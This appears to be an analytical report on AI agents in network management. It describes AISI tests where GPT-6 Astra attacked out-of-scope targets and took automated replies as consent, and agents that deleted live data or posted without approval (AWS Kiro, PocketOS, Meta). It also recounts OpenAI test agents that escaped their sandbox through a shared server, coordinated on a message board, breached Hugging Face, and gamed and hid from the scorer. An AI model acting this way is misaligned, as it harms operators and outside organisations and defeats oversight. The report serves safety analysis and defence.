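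In another version of the test, AISI's instructions explicitly limited the agents to a list of local systems. GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a simulated internet target. In some cases, its output included the argument that the attack was not dangerous or that nobody had forbidden it.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

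AISI's main caveat is that GPT-6 Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and changed its behavior. A model may attack software projects more readily if it treats them as fake, or less readily if it treats the situation as a test of its conduct. The percentages also do not apply to security work in general, because AISI drew on earlier incidents and looked for a failure it already knew about.

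OpenAI draws a more favourable conclusion from its own tests, in which GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be correct, because a model may break fewer rules on average and still break one of them more often, especially if older models were less able to complete the attack involved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that the model may not be reliable in every setting even if no failures were observed.

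### From a security test to a job in network operations

Suppose the agent at the 200-device company runs on GPT-6 Astra and has to restore the supplier's data feed, which failed because of a fault in the supplier's own router. The 29% rate in AISI's tests can't be used to estimate how often it would break into that router, because the agent's access, task and safeguards all differ from those in the tests.

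The agent already holds administrator accounts, which makes an intrusion easier, whereas the models on Zero Energy needed many hours of research to obtain an administrator's password data. The agent could therefore do serious damage even if it ran on a model that failed every cyber range. The range results matter mainly for systems to which the agent has no password. The newest models can probably get further into those systems than most companies assumed in their last risk assessment. Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

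The best reason to expect a much lower rate from the company's agent is that its task is different. AISI told every one of its agents to attack something, and those that went out of bounds extended an attack already under way. The company's agent would have to begin an attack in the middle of a repair, and nothing in its instructions would make breaking into computers seem like part of the work.

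But the failed feed resembles the tests in that the task can seem impossible within the rules. In some of the July runs, the agent believed that no permitted solution existed, and in September it received a list of failed attempts. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules. Network agents will often face such tasks, because many faults lie with a supplier, an internet provider or a cloud service. The agent then has no permitted way to close the ticket, but it may hold a password that would let it do so by breaking the rules. An agent that reports the fault as the supplier's and stops has done its job well, but a company that scores its agent only on closed tickets would count this as a failure.

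The September test also exposes a weakness in how companies might set up approval, because asking before acting makes an agent safer only if someone reads the request. An agent without authority over the supplier's router may ask for permission, receive the standard message that a ticket system sends in answer to every request, and take it as consent. The gate that Shayoni and colleagues tested would reject such a reply because it checks for a separate approval record.

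**Safeguards.** A company that buys access to GPT-6 Astra gets the protections that AISI switched off. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cybersecurity help. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra's safeguards include controls to detect unauthorised behaviour and monitoring of sessions in which the model uses tools. AISI says that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block the kind of attack it saw in September, but that isolation and monitoring may also be needed.

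These protections probably work better against some intrusions than others. OpenAI wants its safeguards to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. A filter has a fair chance of detecting malicious code or a fake identity. It is harder to detect an agent logging in to the supplier's router with a valid password and correcting a setting, because network-management agents routinely do the same on their own company's routers. The filter can't identify the router as the supplier's unless it has the company's inventory. Stricter filters could also block legitimate repairs, as they did for some models on *Incident-Arena*.

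A company may also have no such filters if it uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines without the developer's monitoring. AISI found that two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro also had the highest score on *NetConfArena*, so a company might well choose it to manage a network. Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027.

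**Real or simulated.** If the agents in AISI's tests attacked because they thought the systems weren't real, an agent on a live network might behave better. But an agent can also mistake a real network for a simulation. In the cases where Claude models under test entered real organisations' systems, Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false. Network operators could accidentally cause a similar mistake if their agents test changes on a simulated copy of the network, like the one Cisco describes. An agent that works on both the copy and the original needs a reliable way to tell them apart, and the limits on its account should hold even if it confuses them.

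AISI's tests give reason to treat unrequested intrusion by a network-management agent as a real possibility, but they don't measure how often it would happen. To measure that, researchers could give the agent an administrator's account on an emulated network, leave its safeguards on, and assign it ordinary repairs, including some it could complete only by entering a system that belongs to somebody else. They would then count how often it stopped and called a person.

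## Incident reports: outages and lost or exposed data

Some AI agents given real access for ordinary jobs have done damage even though nobody attacked or deceived them. Four publicised cases from 2024 to 2026 are detailed enough to examine. They involved two coding agents, one agent that answered technical questions inside a company, and one that did chores on its owner's computers. None of these agents ran a company's network.

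### A computer that would not start

Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built a simple agent from Anthropic's Claude that could run commands on his laptop and read the results. In 2024, he didn't know his desktop computer's address on his network, so he asked the agent to log in to it over SSH, a common protocol for controlling a machine remotely. Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot* quotes at length from his post about what followed.

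Shlegeris walked away and forgot about the agent. When he came back ten minutes later, it had found the desktop and logged in, then gone on to look over the system and upgrade software, including the kernel (the core of the operating system). The machine still wasn't using the new kernel, so the agent edited the settings of the program that starts the operating system. After that, the computer no longer started.

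Shlegeris had seen the edit and let the agent continue because it amused him, so he was partly responsible for the damage. According to t3n's *KI-Agent macht sich zum Systemadministrator*, he called the incident his own mistake because he had neither told the agent to stop once it was connected nor set any other limits. He planned to have the same agent repair the computer.

Each of the agent's steps was routine maintenance, but nobody had asked for any step after the login. At the 200-device company, an agent asked only to check whether it can reach the warehouse switch might notice that the switch's software is out of date and update it. The switch would then restart, disconnecting all 20 access points in the middle of the working day.

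### The AWS interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a tool that shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, their spending was disrupted for 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes to the system. According to The Decoder, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the tool runs. The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026 in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter.

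Deleting and rebuilding is a sensible way to repair a test system, because it gives a clean start and nobody is using the system. On a live service, customers have to wait for the rebuild to finish. The network equivalent would be erasing a router's configuration and loading a new one, which could disconnect the agent before it finishes.

Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

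In its public reply, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on), and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions and prompted no customer inquiries. An Amazon spokesperson called the event "brief" in an email to Reuters. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

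Amazon and the newspaper disagree about what caused the outage, but Amazon's reply does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The newspaper also described the outage as far smaller than the one in October 2025, which took many AWS customers' applications offline for 15 hours. An internal Amazon report on the event could help settle the question of cause. Neither Amazon's reply nor the newspaper's story explains what the engineers had wanted Kiro to fix.

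Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about whether there was a second outage. Three employees told the newspaper that an older AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first answered that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the earlier incident had not affected any AWS service that customers use. It later said publicly that the claim that a second event affected AWS was "entirely false". Both answers can be true if the earlier incident disrupted only internal systems, but someone who read only the public reply might conclude that there had been no earlier incident.

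A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after several more incidents at Amazon. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents seen by two news organisations originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and CNBC reported that the reference was removed before the meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI. It again blamed user error, and said its systems had let the effects spread too far.

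### PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its main database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. When it found a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. To do this, it searched for a token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to the entire Railway account.

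The agent sent a single command to delete the volume, and Railway's API carried it out in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and its backups appeared to have been deleted too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

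*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, reports that the company recovered the database, and Tom's Hardware also reports that PocketOS got its data back. Railway keeps a separate set of backups at another site for disasters, and Abdelwahab says the command had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane was therefore wrong about the backups, but he was describing what he could see. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

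Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface for programs, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface.

Crane and Railway still disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, for a single workspace or project, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Even a narrower token, created to manage the live service's web addresses, might have been able to delete that service's data. As Abdelwahab describes them, narrower tokens limit which systems a program can reach, and he mentions finer permissions only for outside applications that a user logs in to through Railway.

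When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken its rules. This answer, which Crane calls a confession and treats as proof, is much weaker evidence than the command itself, because the model wrote it afterwards and a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. One of the rules the agent quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule did not cover a deletion at a hosting company. A list of forbidden commands in an agent's instructions will usually omit some dangerous ones.

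The PocketOS incident is the closest of the four to the earlier example of an agent that logs in to a supplier's router with a password from a configuration file. When the agent met an obstacle, it searched for a credential and used a token that nobody had given it for that purpose. But the token belonged to PocketOS, so the agent exceeded its task without breaking into anyone else's system.

### Meta's data exposure of March 2026

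An agent at Meta contributed to a data exposure without changing any system itself. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The Information, which saw an internal incident report, reported that the agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

An employee followed the advice, which contained errors. As a result, engineers could see sensitive company and user data without authorisation for almost two hours, according to Futurism. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second most serious level on its scale. A spokesperson confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". There was reportedly no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

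The spokesperson also said that the agent had made no technical changes and that the employee knew from a notice beneath the answer that it came from a bot. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) notes that an employee told The Information that security issues other than the wrong advice made the incident more severe.

The Meta agent's only reported action was posting a message. This is close to the read-only copilot in the table of autonomy levels, whose mistakes should mostly waste an engineer's time, as long as somebody checks the advice. But the engineer who had requested the analysis did not get to approve the answer before it was posted, and someone acted on it despite the notice. A network engineer could expose data in the same way by copying an agent's suggested firewall rule into the equipment, even if the agent has no write access.

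### "AI error" or "access error"

Amazon's explanation and its employees' explanation make different predictions. If the problem is access, an engineer or an ordinary script with the same permissions should do about as much damage as the agent. Narrower permissions would then help a lot, and replacing the agent with a better model would help little. If the problem is the agent's judgement, the agent should do more damage than engineers who have the same permissions and do similar work, and a better model should do less damage.

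To find out, a company would have to count harmful changes by agents and by engineers under the same conditions. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the newspaper's report gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether Amazon made that comparison. DBA-Bench, the database test described earlier, compared agents with people and found that the people repaired far more faults safely.

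Both explanations can be true of the same incident, because damage usually requires both a harmful choice and an account with the permissions to carry it out. In all four cases, changing either the choice or the permissions would probably have prevented the harm.

| Case | Same access, better choice | Same choice, narrower access |
|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris's desktop | The agent stops after logging in | An account without administrator rights can't replace the kernel |
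| AWS | Kiro repairs the environment without deleting it | The role does not allow Kiro to delete a live environment |
| PocketOS | The agent reports the mismatched credential and stops | Railway rejects the deletion because the token covers only web addresses |
| Meta | The agent shows its draft to the engineer first | The employee's account can't open the data to other staff |

Suppose an agent chooses a destructive action in one of every 1,000 repairs, and its account permits half of those actions. One repair in 2,000 then does damage. Cutting the permitted share from 50% to 5% reduces the rate to one in 20,000, and so does making the agent choose destructive actions a tenth as often. In this example, asking which factor was the "real" cause mostly means asking which one the company should have fixed.

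Although "any developer tool" could have caused the same outage, an ordinary script with Crane's token would have added and removed web addresses for years without trouble, because its author would have had no reason to make it delete a volume. The agent searched for a way around an obstacle and found an excess permission that nobody had noticed. Abdelwahab similarly writes that an agent's actions are less closely tied to its task than a person's are. Permissions that were harmless in practice can therefore become dangerous once a company introduces an agent.

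TechTarget treats the AWS case as a failure to review the AI's output, not purely an access error or an AI error. A second engineer might have stopped the deletion even if Kiro had the same permissions and made the same decision.

Most of the people assigning blame had something at stake, though Shlegeris, who blamed himself, had no product to defend. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies. Some of the employees who spoke to the newspaper doubted the tools' usefulness while Amazon was pushing for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Crane, whose customers were angry or stranded, had already contacted lawyers and blamed Railway more than Cursor. Railway's explanation of the deletion also promotes its own products for connecting agents.

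A company that runs a network can narrow an agent's permissions immediately, but it depends mostly on the model's developer to improve the agent's judgement. Permissions can't rule out every harmful action, however. A coding agent rarely needs to delete a live database, but a network-management agent has to disable ports and change routes as part of its job. An account that can isolate an infected machine may also be able to isolate the wrong one, so the agent's judgement matters even if the company has configured every account correctly.

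### Routers, firewalls, name servers and telecom networks

A limited search of news reports since June 2026 found no case of an AI agent causing an outage of routers, firewalls, name servers or a telecom network. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because the search may have missed reports and companies often disclose little about their failures.

The outages of November 2026 are the nearest candidates for outages caused by an AI agent managing a network, but the one at the FAA began with a router that a human technician had installed. Later reporting has mostly strengthened the theory that AI contributed indirectly, by finding flaws that were then patched in a hurry. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some of these patches have caused failures. Head Topics' *Wall Street and NSA Reveal Tech Outages Caused by Rapid AI-Patched Security* repeats a claim that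 bank executives and NSA officials privately told members of Congress the same thing.

The claim, if correct, would help explain the JPMorgan failure. But it comes third-hand from three unnamed sources, and the article extends it to Microsoft and the FAA, where it fits badly. Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* reports that Clayton told Congress officials had no indication that the events were related.

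Public suspicion of AI is also poor evidence here. The Cato Institute's opinion article *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* cites reports that, during the outages, automated social media accounts spread conspiracy theories blaming AI. The think tank generally opposes heavy regulation.

### How incidents become public

None of the four cases became public through routine disclosure. Shlegeris and Crane posted about theirs, and journalists learned of the other two from employees or internal documents. The AWS interruption took two months to become public. Cases that come out this way are likely to be entertaining, alarming or embarrassing to a large company, such as an agent deleting a company's data in nine seconds. Minor errors are less likely to be reported, and a failure that a company quietly repairs may never become public.

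Details also change as other outlets and databases repeat them. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), describes a 30-hour outage, the deletion of all backups and significant data loss. The 30-hour figure probably comes from Crane's post, which gives it as the time since the deletion. Railway later recovered the data, though. The Reuters story in The Standard places both Amazon outages in December, although the original report dates only one of them to that month. Neowin says Shlegeris had asked his agent to update software, but according to the post it quotes, he had asked only for a connection. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* is more careful, presenting the main claims about the Meta case as allegations from press reports.

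A count of database entries meant to measure the danger will therefore include some errors along with the incidents. A larger problem is that these reports, like those of the older outages, leave out the work that went well. If engineers at Amazon had let agents make 1,000 unsupervised repairs, two outages would be a failure rate of one in 500, but if they had allowed a million, the rate would be one in 500,000. The reports are compatible with either rate, and Amazon would need to publish its records to narrow the range.

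Incident reports are also biased towards failures that somebody notices. Crane's customers knew within a day that their bookings were missing, whereas a firewall rule that lets guests reach the payment servers might never lead to a report.

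## Incident reports: AI agents used in or carrying out intrusions

Agents have also broken into real organisations' systems, both with and without human orders. In the best-documented intrusion that nobody ordered, agents taking a security test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. In the deliberate cases, criminals and spies used agents to attack their victims, often with a tool called ARTEX, which the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned about in November 2026. None of these agents had been assigned to manage a network.

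### The test behind the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent is given a software flaw and has to build a working attack that exploits it. The agent proves its success by retrieving a flag, as in AISI's puzzles. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and other agents. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, for the same reason AISI does in its tests.

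Two models took part in the intrusion. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with long tasks and to collaborate with other agents.

Many of the tasks probably had no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%). These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. The benchmark's developers had not meant to include impossible tasks, but it is hard to know in advance whether an attacker can exploit a given flaw.

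### How the isolation failed

The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal server called Artifactory, which supplied packages without giving the sandboxes direct internet access. Many agents used the same login, so the server linked sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. The server could also reach the internet.

In May, an agent in a training run could not get a file that its task required. It left a note on the Artifactory server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By the end of May, some agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. In late June, others gained administrator rights over the server.

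OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, removed the shared login and blocked the flaws it knew about. Agents were back on the internet within two days and soon had a new message board. On 9 July, one of them exploited another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to bypass OpenAI's controls on outgoing traffic.

The rule against direct internet access mostly kept the sandboxes from contacting outside addresses themselves, but the agents got a trusted server to do it for them. A company could make the same mistake with a network-management agent if it blocks the agent's own traffic but lets the agent instruct a controller that can connect anywhere.

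### From exposed passwords to Hugging Face's servers

On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The credentials were valid and allowed their holders to upload files.

The next morning, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset. When a Hugging Face server processed it, the server returned some of its internal settings, including working credentials for the company's systems. Other agents did the same, and by the afternoon one of them could run commands on a server. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrative access to several clusters, groups of machines that a company manages together.

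The agents moved between systems largely by collecting credentials on one and using them to get into the next. They used a key for Hugging Face's VPN to connect an outside machine to the company's internal network, which got them past the network rules that protected its source code. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also obtained working credentials for the company's cloud accounts and its staff messaging system. One agent altered private source code and proposed the change, but it never reached the live service.

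The outside machine, which belonged to neither company, was a computing environment that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider. Agents had broken into it on 9 July. They also used somebody's account at another hosting service to store stolen credentials and attack files. The Salt Typhoon attackers similarly used routers of no interest in themselves to reach other networks.

The agents took little compared with what their access allowed. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no sign of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications it hosts. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the security tests. An intruder who wanted money could have used the same credentials to do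 far more damage.

### What the agents knew and wanted

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks, which suggests that the agents did not regard Hugging Face as part of the exercise. The agents joined because they thought the attack would help the other agents on the message board. An early account in Fortune (2026) said that the AI was just completing a task and "didn't know it was hacking", but the researchers' findings contradict the second claim.

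The researchers also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the agents' search for ready-made solutions. Both accounts describe cheating on a test, and neither suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. Some agents also tried to hide from the scorer how they had obtained their answers.

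About 1,200 agents used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious.

Neither number is a rate of intrusion for agents in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those that attacked Hugging Face were no more than a few percent of the total. That share may be too low, because most of the others may never have found the message board, and nobody knows what they would have done there. The 90% figure may be too high, because it describes agents that had already spent hours with others trying to cheat.

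Wijk and colleagues acknowledge limits to their work. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, apart from removals noted in the report, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training.

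OpenAI's own report on the training describes an exercise in which an agent had to publish a post on an imitation social network and make its "updated" time show a particular value. The page offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had full control of the machine, and used that control to change the time. The training process rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model.

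A company could reward the same behaviour without noticing if it trains or selects its network agents by the number of tickets they close.

Some evidence suggests that agents in commercial products behave better. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software used in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the rate was less than 1% of the rate with the simpler test instructions. The result is preliminary and comes from the company that sells Codex, which does not report either rate. A company that builds its own network agent would write its own instructions, so it could not count on the same improvement.

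In the Anthropic cases mentioned earlier, the company had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation, so correct information might have stopped them. OpenAI's agents recognised that they had gone beyond what they were allowed to do, but continued.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
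|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, a team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator rights over Artifactory and scanned the internal network | Staff traced a scanning alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff found an unauthorised user and other signs of administrator access, then took the server offline |
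| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Security tests had resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No alert led OpenAI to the attack |
| 19–20 July | Broke into OpenAI's own cloud systems | Staff investigated an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were involved until 20 July, about nine days after they had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

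Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The alert of 27 June is the most instructive, because the monitoring worked but staff misjudged what the scanning meant. They found its source, recognised it as an approved test, and let it continue.

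OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI is judging in hindsight, and an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The company now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

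An attack on OpenAI itself finally exposed the agents. In a separate test on 19 July, agents based on another unreleased model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left on Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator rights. They then entered OpenAI's cloud systems and created new public entry points, which may have exposed part of the internal network to the internet. Agents that day also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

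Those entry points are the part of the incident closest to the harm that a network-management agent could do, because they changed which traffic could reach an internal network. The only outage in OpenAI's account is the failure of Artifactory on 4 July. The agents caused it by using the server too heavily, though they depended on the server and so had no reason to take it down.

When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion, its staff wanted AI models to help reconstruct roughly 17,600 actions by the intruders. Commercial models refused to process the attack code because their safeguards wrongly classified the requests as misuse. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face used its own AI analysis agents for the work. A company that plans to investigate intrusions with AI should check beforehand whether its supplier's model will process attack code.

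Legal responsibility for such an intrusion is unsettled. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier asks why prosecutors should not charge OpenAI under the main US law against hacking, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. The same question would arise if a company's network agent entered a supplier's router without orders from anyone at the company.

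### ARTEX

Attackers can also misuse agents deliberately, without any isolation failure. ARTEX is a free program released in July 2026 for what its developer said was authorised security testing. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX divides it into tasks for several agents, which scan the target, look for weaknesses, steal credentials and move deeper into the network. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

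In an alert on 13 November, the FBI said that various attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations that included banks, governments, manufacturers and telecom companies (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, 2026). Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the instances of ARTEX that attackers controlled. The FBI attributes this to the models' capability, low price and lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the work as a security test. Stricter safeguards at one developer therefore do little to stop attackers who can use another developer's model.

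According to the FBI, ARTEX is particularly good at finding systems that receive little attention, such as supplier portals, old services and connections to outside companies. The supplier's remote connection to the factory at the 200-device company is one such system, because nobody looks at it while the machines are running. It also gives direct access to the network.

Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, though IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) notes that this was the fastest case, not an average. The alert also describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy, so it may well set off alarms, but an overnight alarm is of little use if no one can respond until morning.

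Copies of ARTEX still circulate, although the developer withdrew the original on 8 October. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) points out that this figure does not show how many belonged to criminals.

### How many victims

Reports of the damage from ARTEX often count attempts as successes, most clearly in the case of an attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup. ConnectWise sells IT management software to service providers, which look after the systems of many smaller companies. The attackers took over identities that applications use to log in and tried them on the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 organisations.

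The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attack "gave access to" all of these organisations, and Infosecurity Magazine uses similar wording. IBTimes UK and NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) describe the figure as attempted sign-ins. The second reading fits better with the security company Huntress's count of at least 162 compromised organisations, reported in iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). That would be about 7% of the organisations the attackers targeted.

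Even 162 organisations is a large number for one campaign. The attackers reached so many because the organisations shared a supplier, just as the 80 customers in the earlier example share a provider.

Reports on Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, differ even more. The Vanguard USA says the group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, while iAfrica says it attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. Both cite the security company CrowdStrike. The figure of 140 may again count targets attacked rather than breached. The difference matters for judging how well these agents work, because nine successes among 200 targets would be a success rate below 5%.

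Attackers used ARTEX against banks in South Korea and took personal information about some 67,000 people. IBTimes Australia reports that the institutions lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. iAfrica reports that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which the suspects stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

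The agents' own records do not reliably show whether their attacks succeeded. Amazon captured records of ARTEX agents on decoy systems in October and November. In the most prominent campaign, the agents stole keys for commercial AI models, which the attackers used to pay for further searches. Amazon could not verify the agents' claims about what they achieved on systems it could not observe. Agents in benchmark tests also submit incorrect work as finished, so some of the claimed break-ins may not have happened.

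### How much of the work the agents do

Attacks described as "autonomous" vary widely in how much of the work the agent does and how much the attacker does. Taiwan's government reported one of the most automated cases. In July 2026, agents mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, an article by the security vendor Tenable, calls the attack "near-autonomous" but does not establish which decisions people made.

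Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a case in which an attacker sent instructions by chat message to an agent running on a DeepSeek model. The agent looked for targets and their weaknesses, found attack tools and started attacks without further help. The confirmed damage, however, came from attacks that the person carried out by hand.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied how a range of attackers use AI and concluded that the result depends largely on the attacker's skill. Unskilled attackers produce working tools that they cannot improve, while skilled ones gain much more. The FBI, however, warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks. Both can be right if a packaged tool can get an attacker into a bank that lacks multifactor authentication but not into a well-defended one.

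Attackers have also used AI against network equipment. Arete, a company that helps victims of cyberattacks, describes an attacker who broke into FortiGate devices, a widely used make of firewall, and gained the same kind of control over them that a network-management agent often has. The attacker used commercial AI tools to write the scripts and attack plans, and could therefore work at a scale that would normally take a larger group. Arete does not think AI replaces technical skill, and it recommends familiar defences such as prompt patching and multifactor authentication.

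Patching software promptly is becoming harder. Google reported in November that attackers use AI to compare software before and after a patch, find the flaw the patch corrects, and build an attack on it. The Hacker News (2026) gives the September example of flaws in PaperCut, a printer management program. Delaying a patch gives these attackers more time, but rushing it can cause an outage, as some officials suspect happened in November.

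Attackers target AI agents as well as use them. HSToday's *Adversaries Weaponize and Target AI at Scale According to Threat Hunting Report* summarises a 2025 report in which CrowdStrike found attackers breaking into the tools companies use to build AI agents, then stealing credentials and installing malicious software. A company's network-management agent would be an attractive target for such attacks because its platform stores credentials for hundreds of devices.

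### Unordered and deliberate intrusions compared

The two kinds of intrusion look alike from the victim's side.

| | Hugging Face, July 2026 | ARTEX campaigns, from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target | The agents | The attackers |
| Entry point | Users' exposed credentials, then a flaw in how servers processed datasets | Neglected systems, stolen application identities, accounts without multifactor authentication |
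| Speed | Under 13 hours from one server to administrative access in several clusters | Under three hours from first targeting to privileged access, in the fastest cases |
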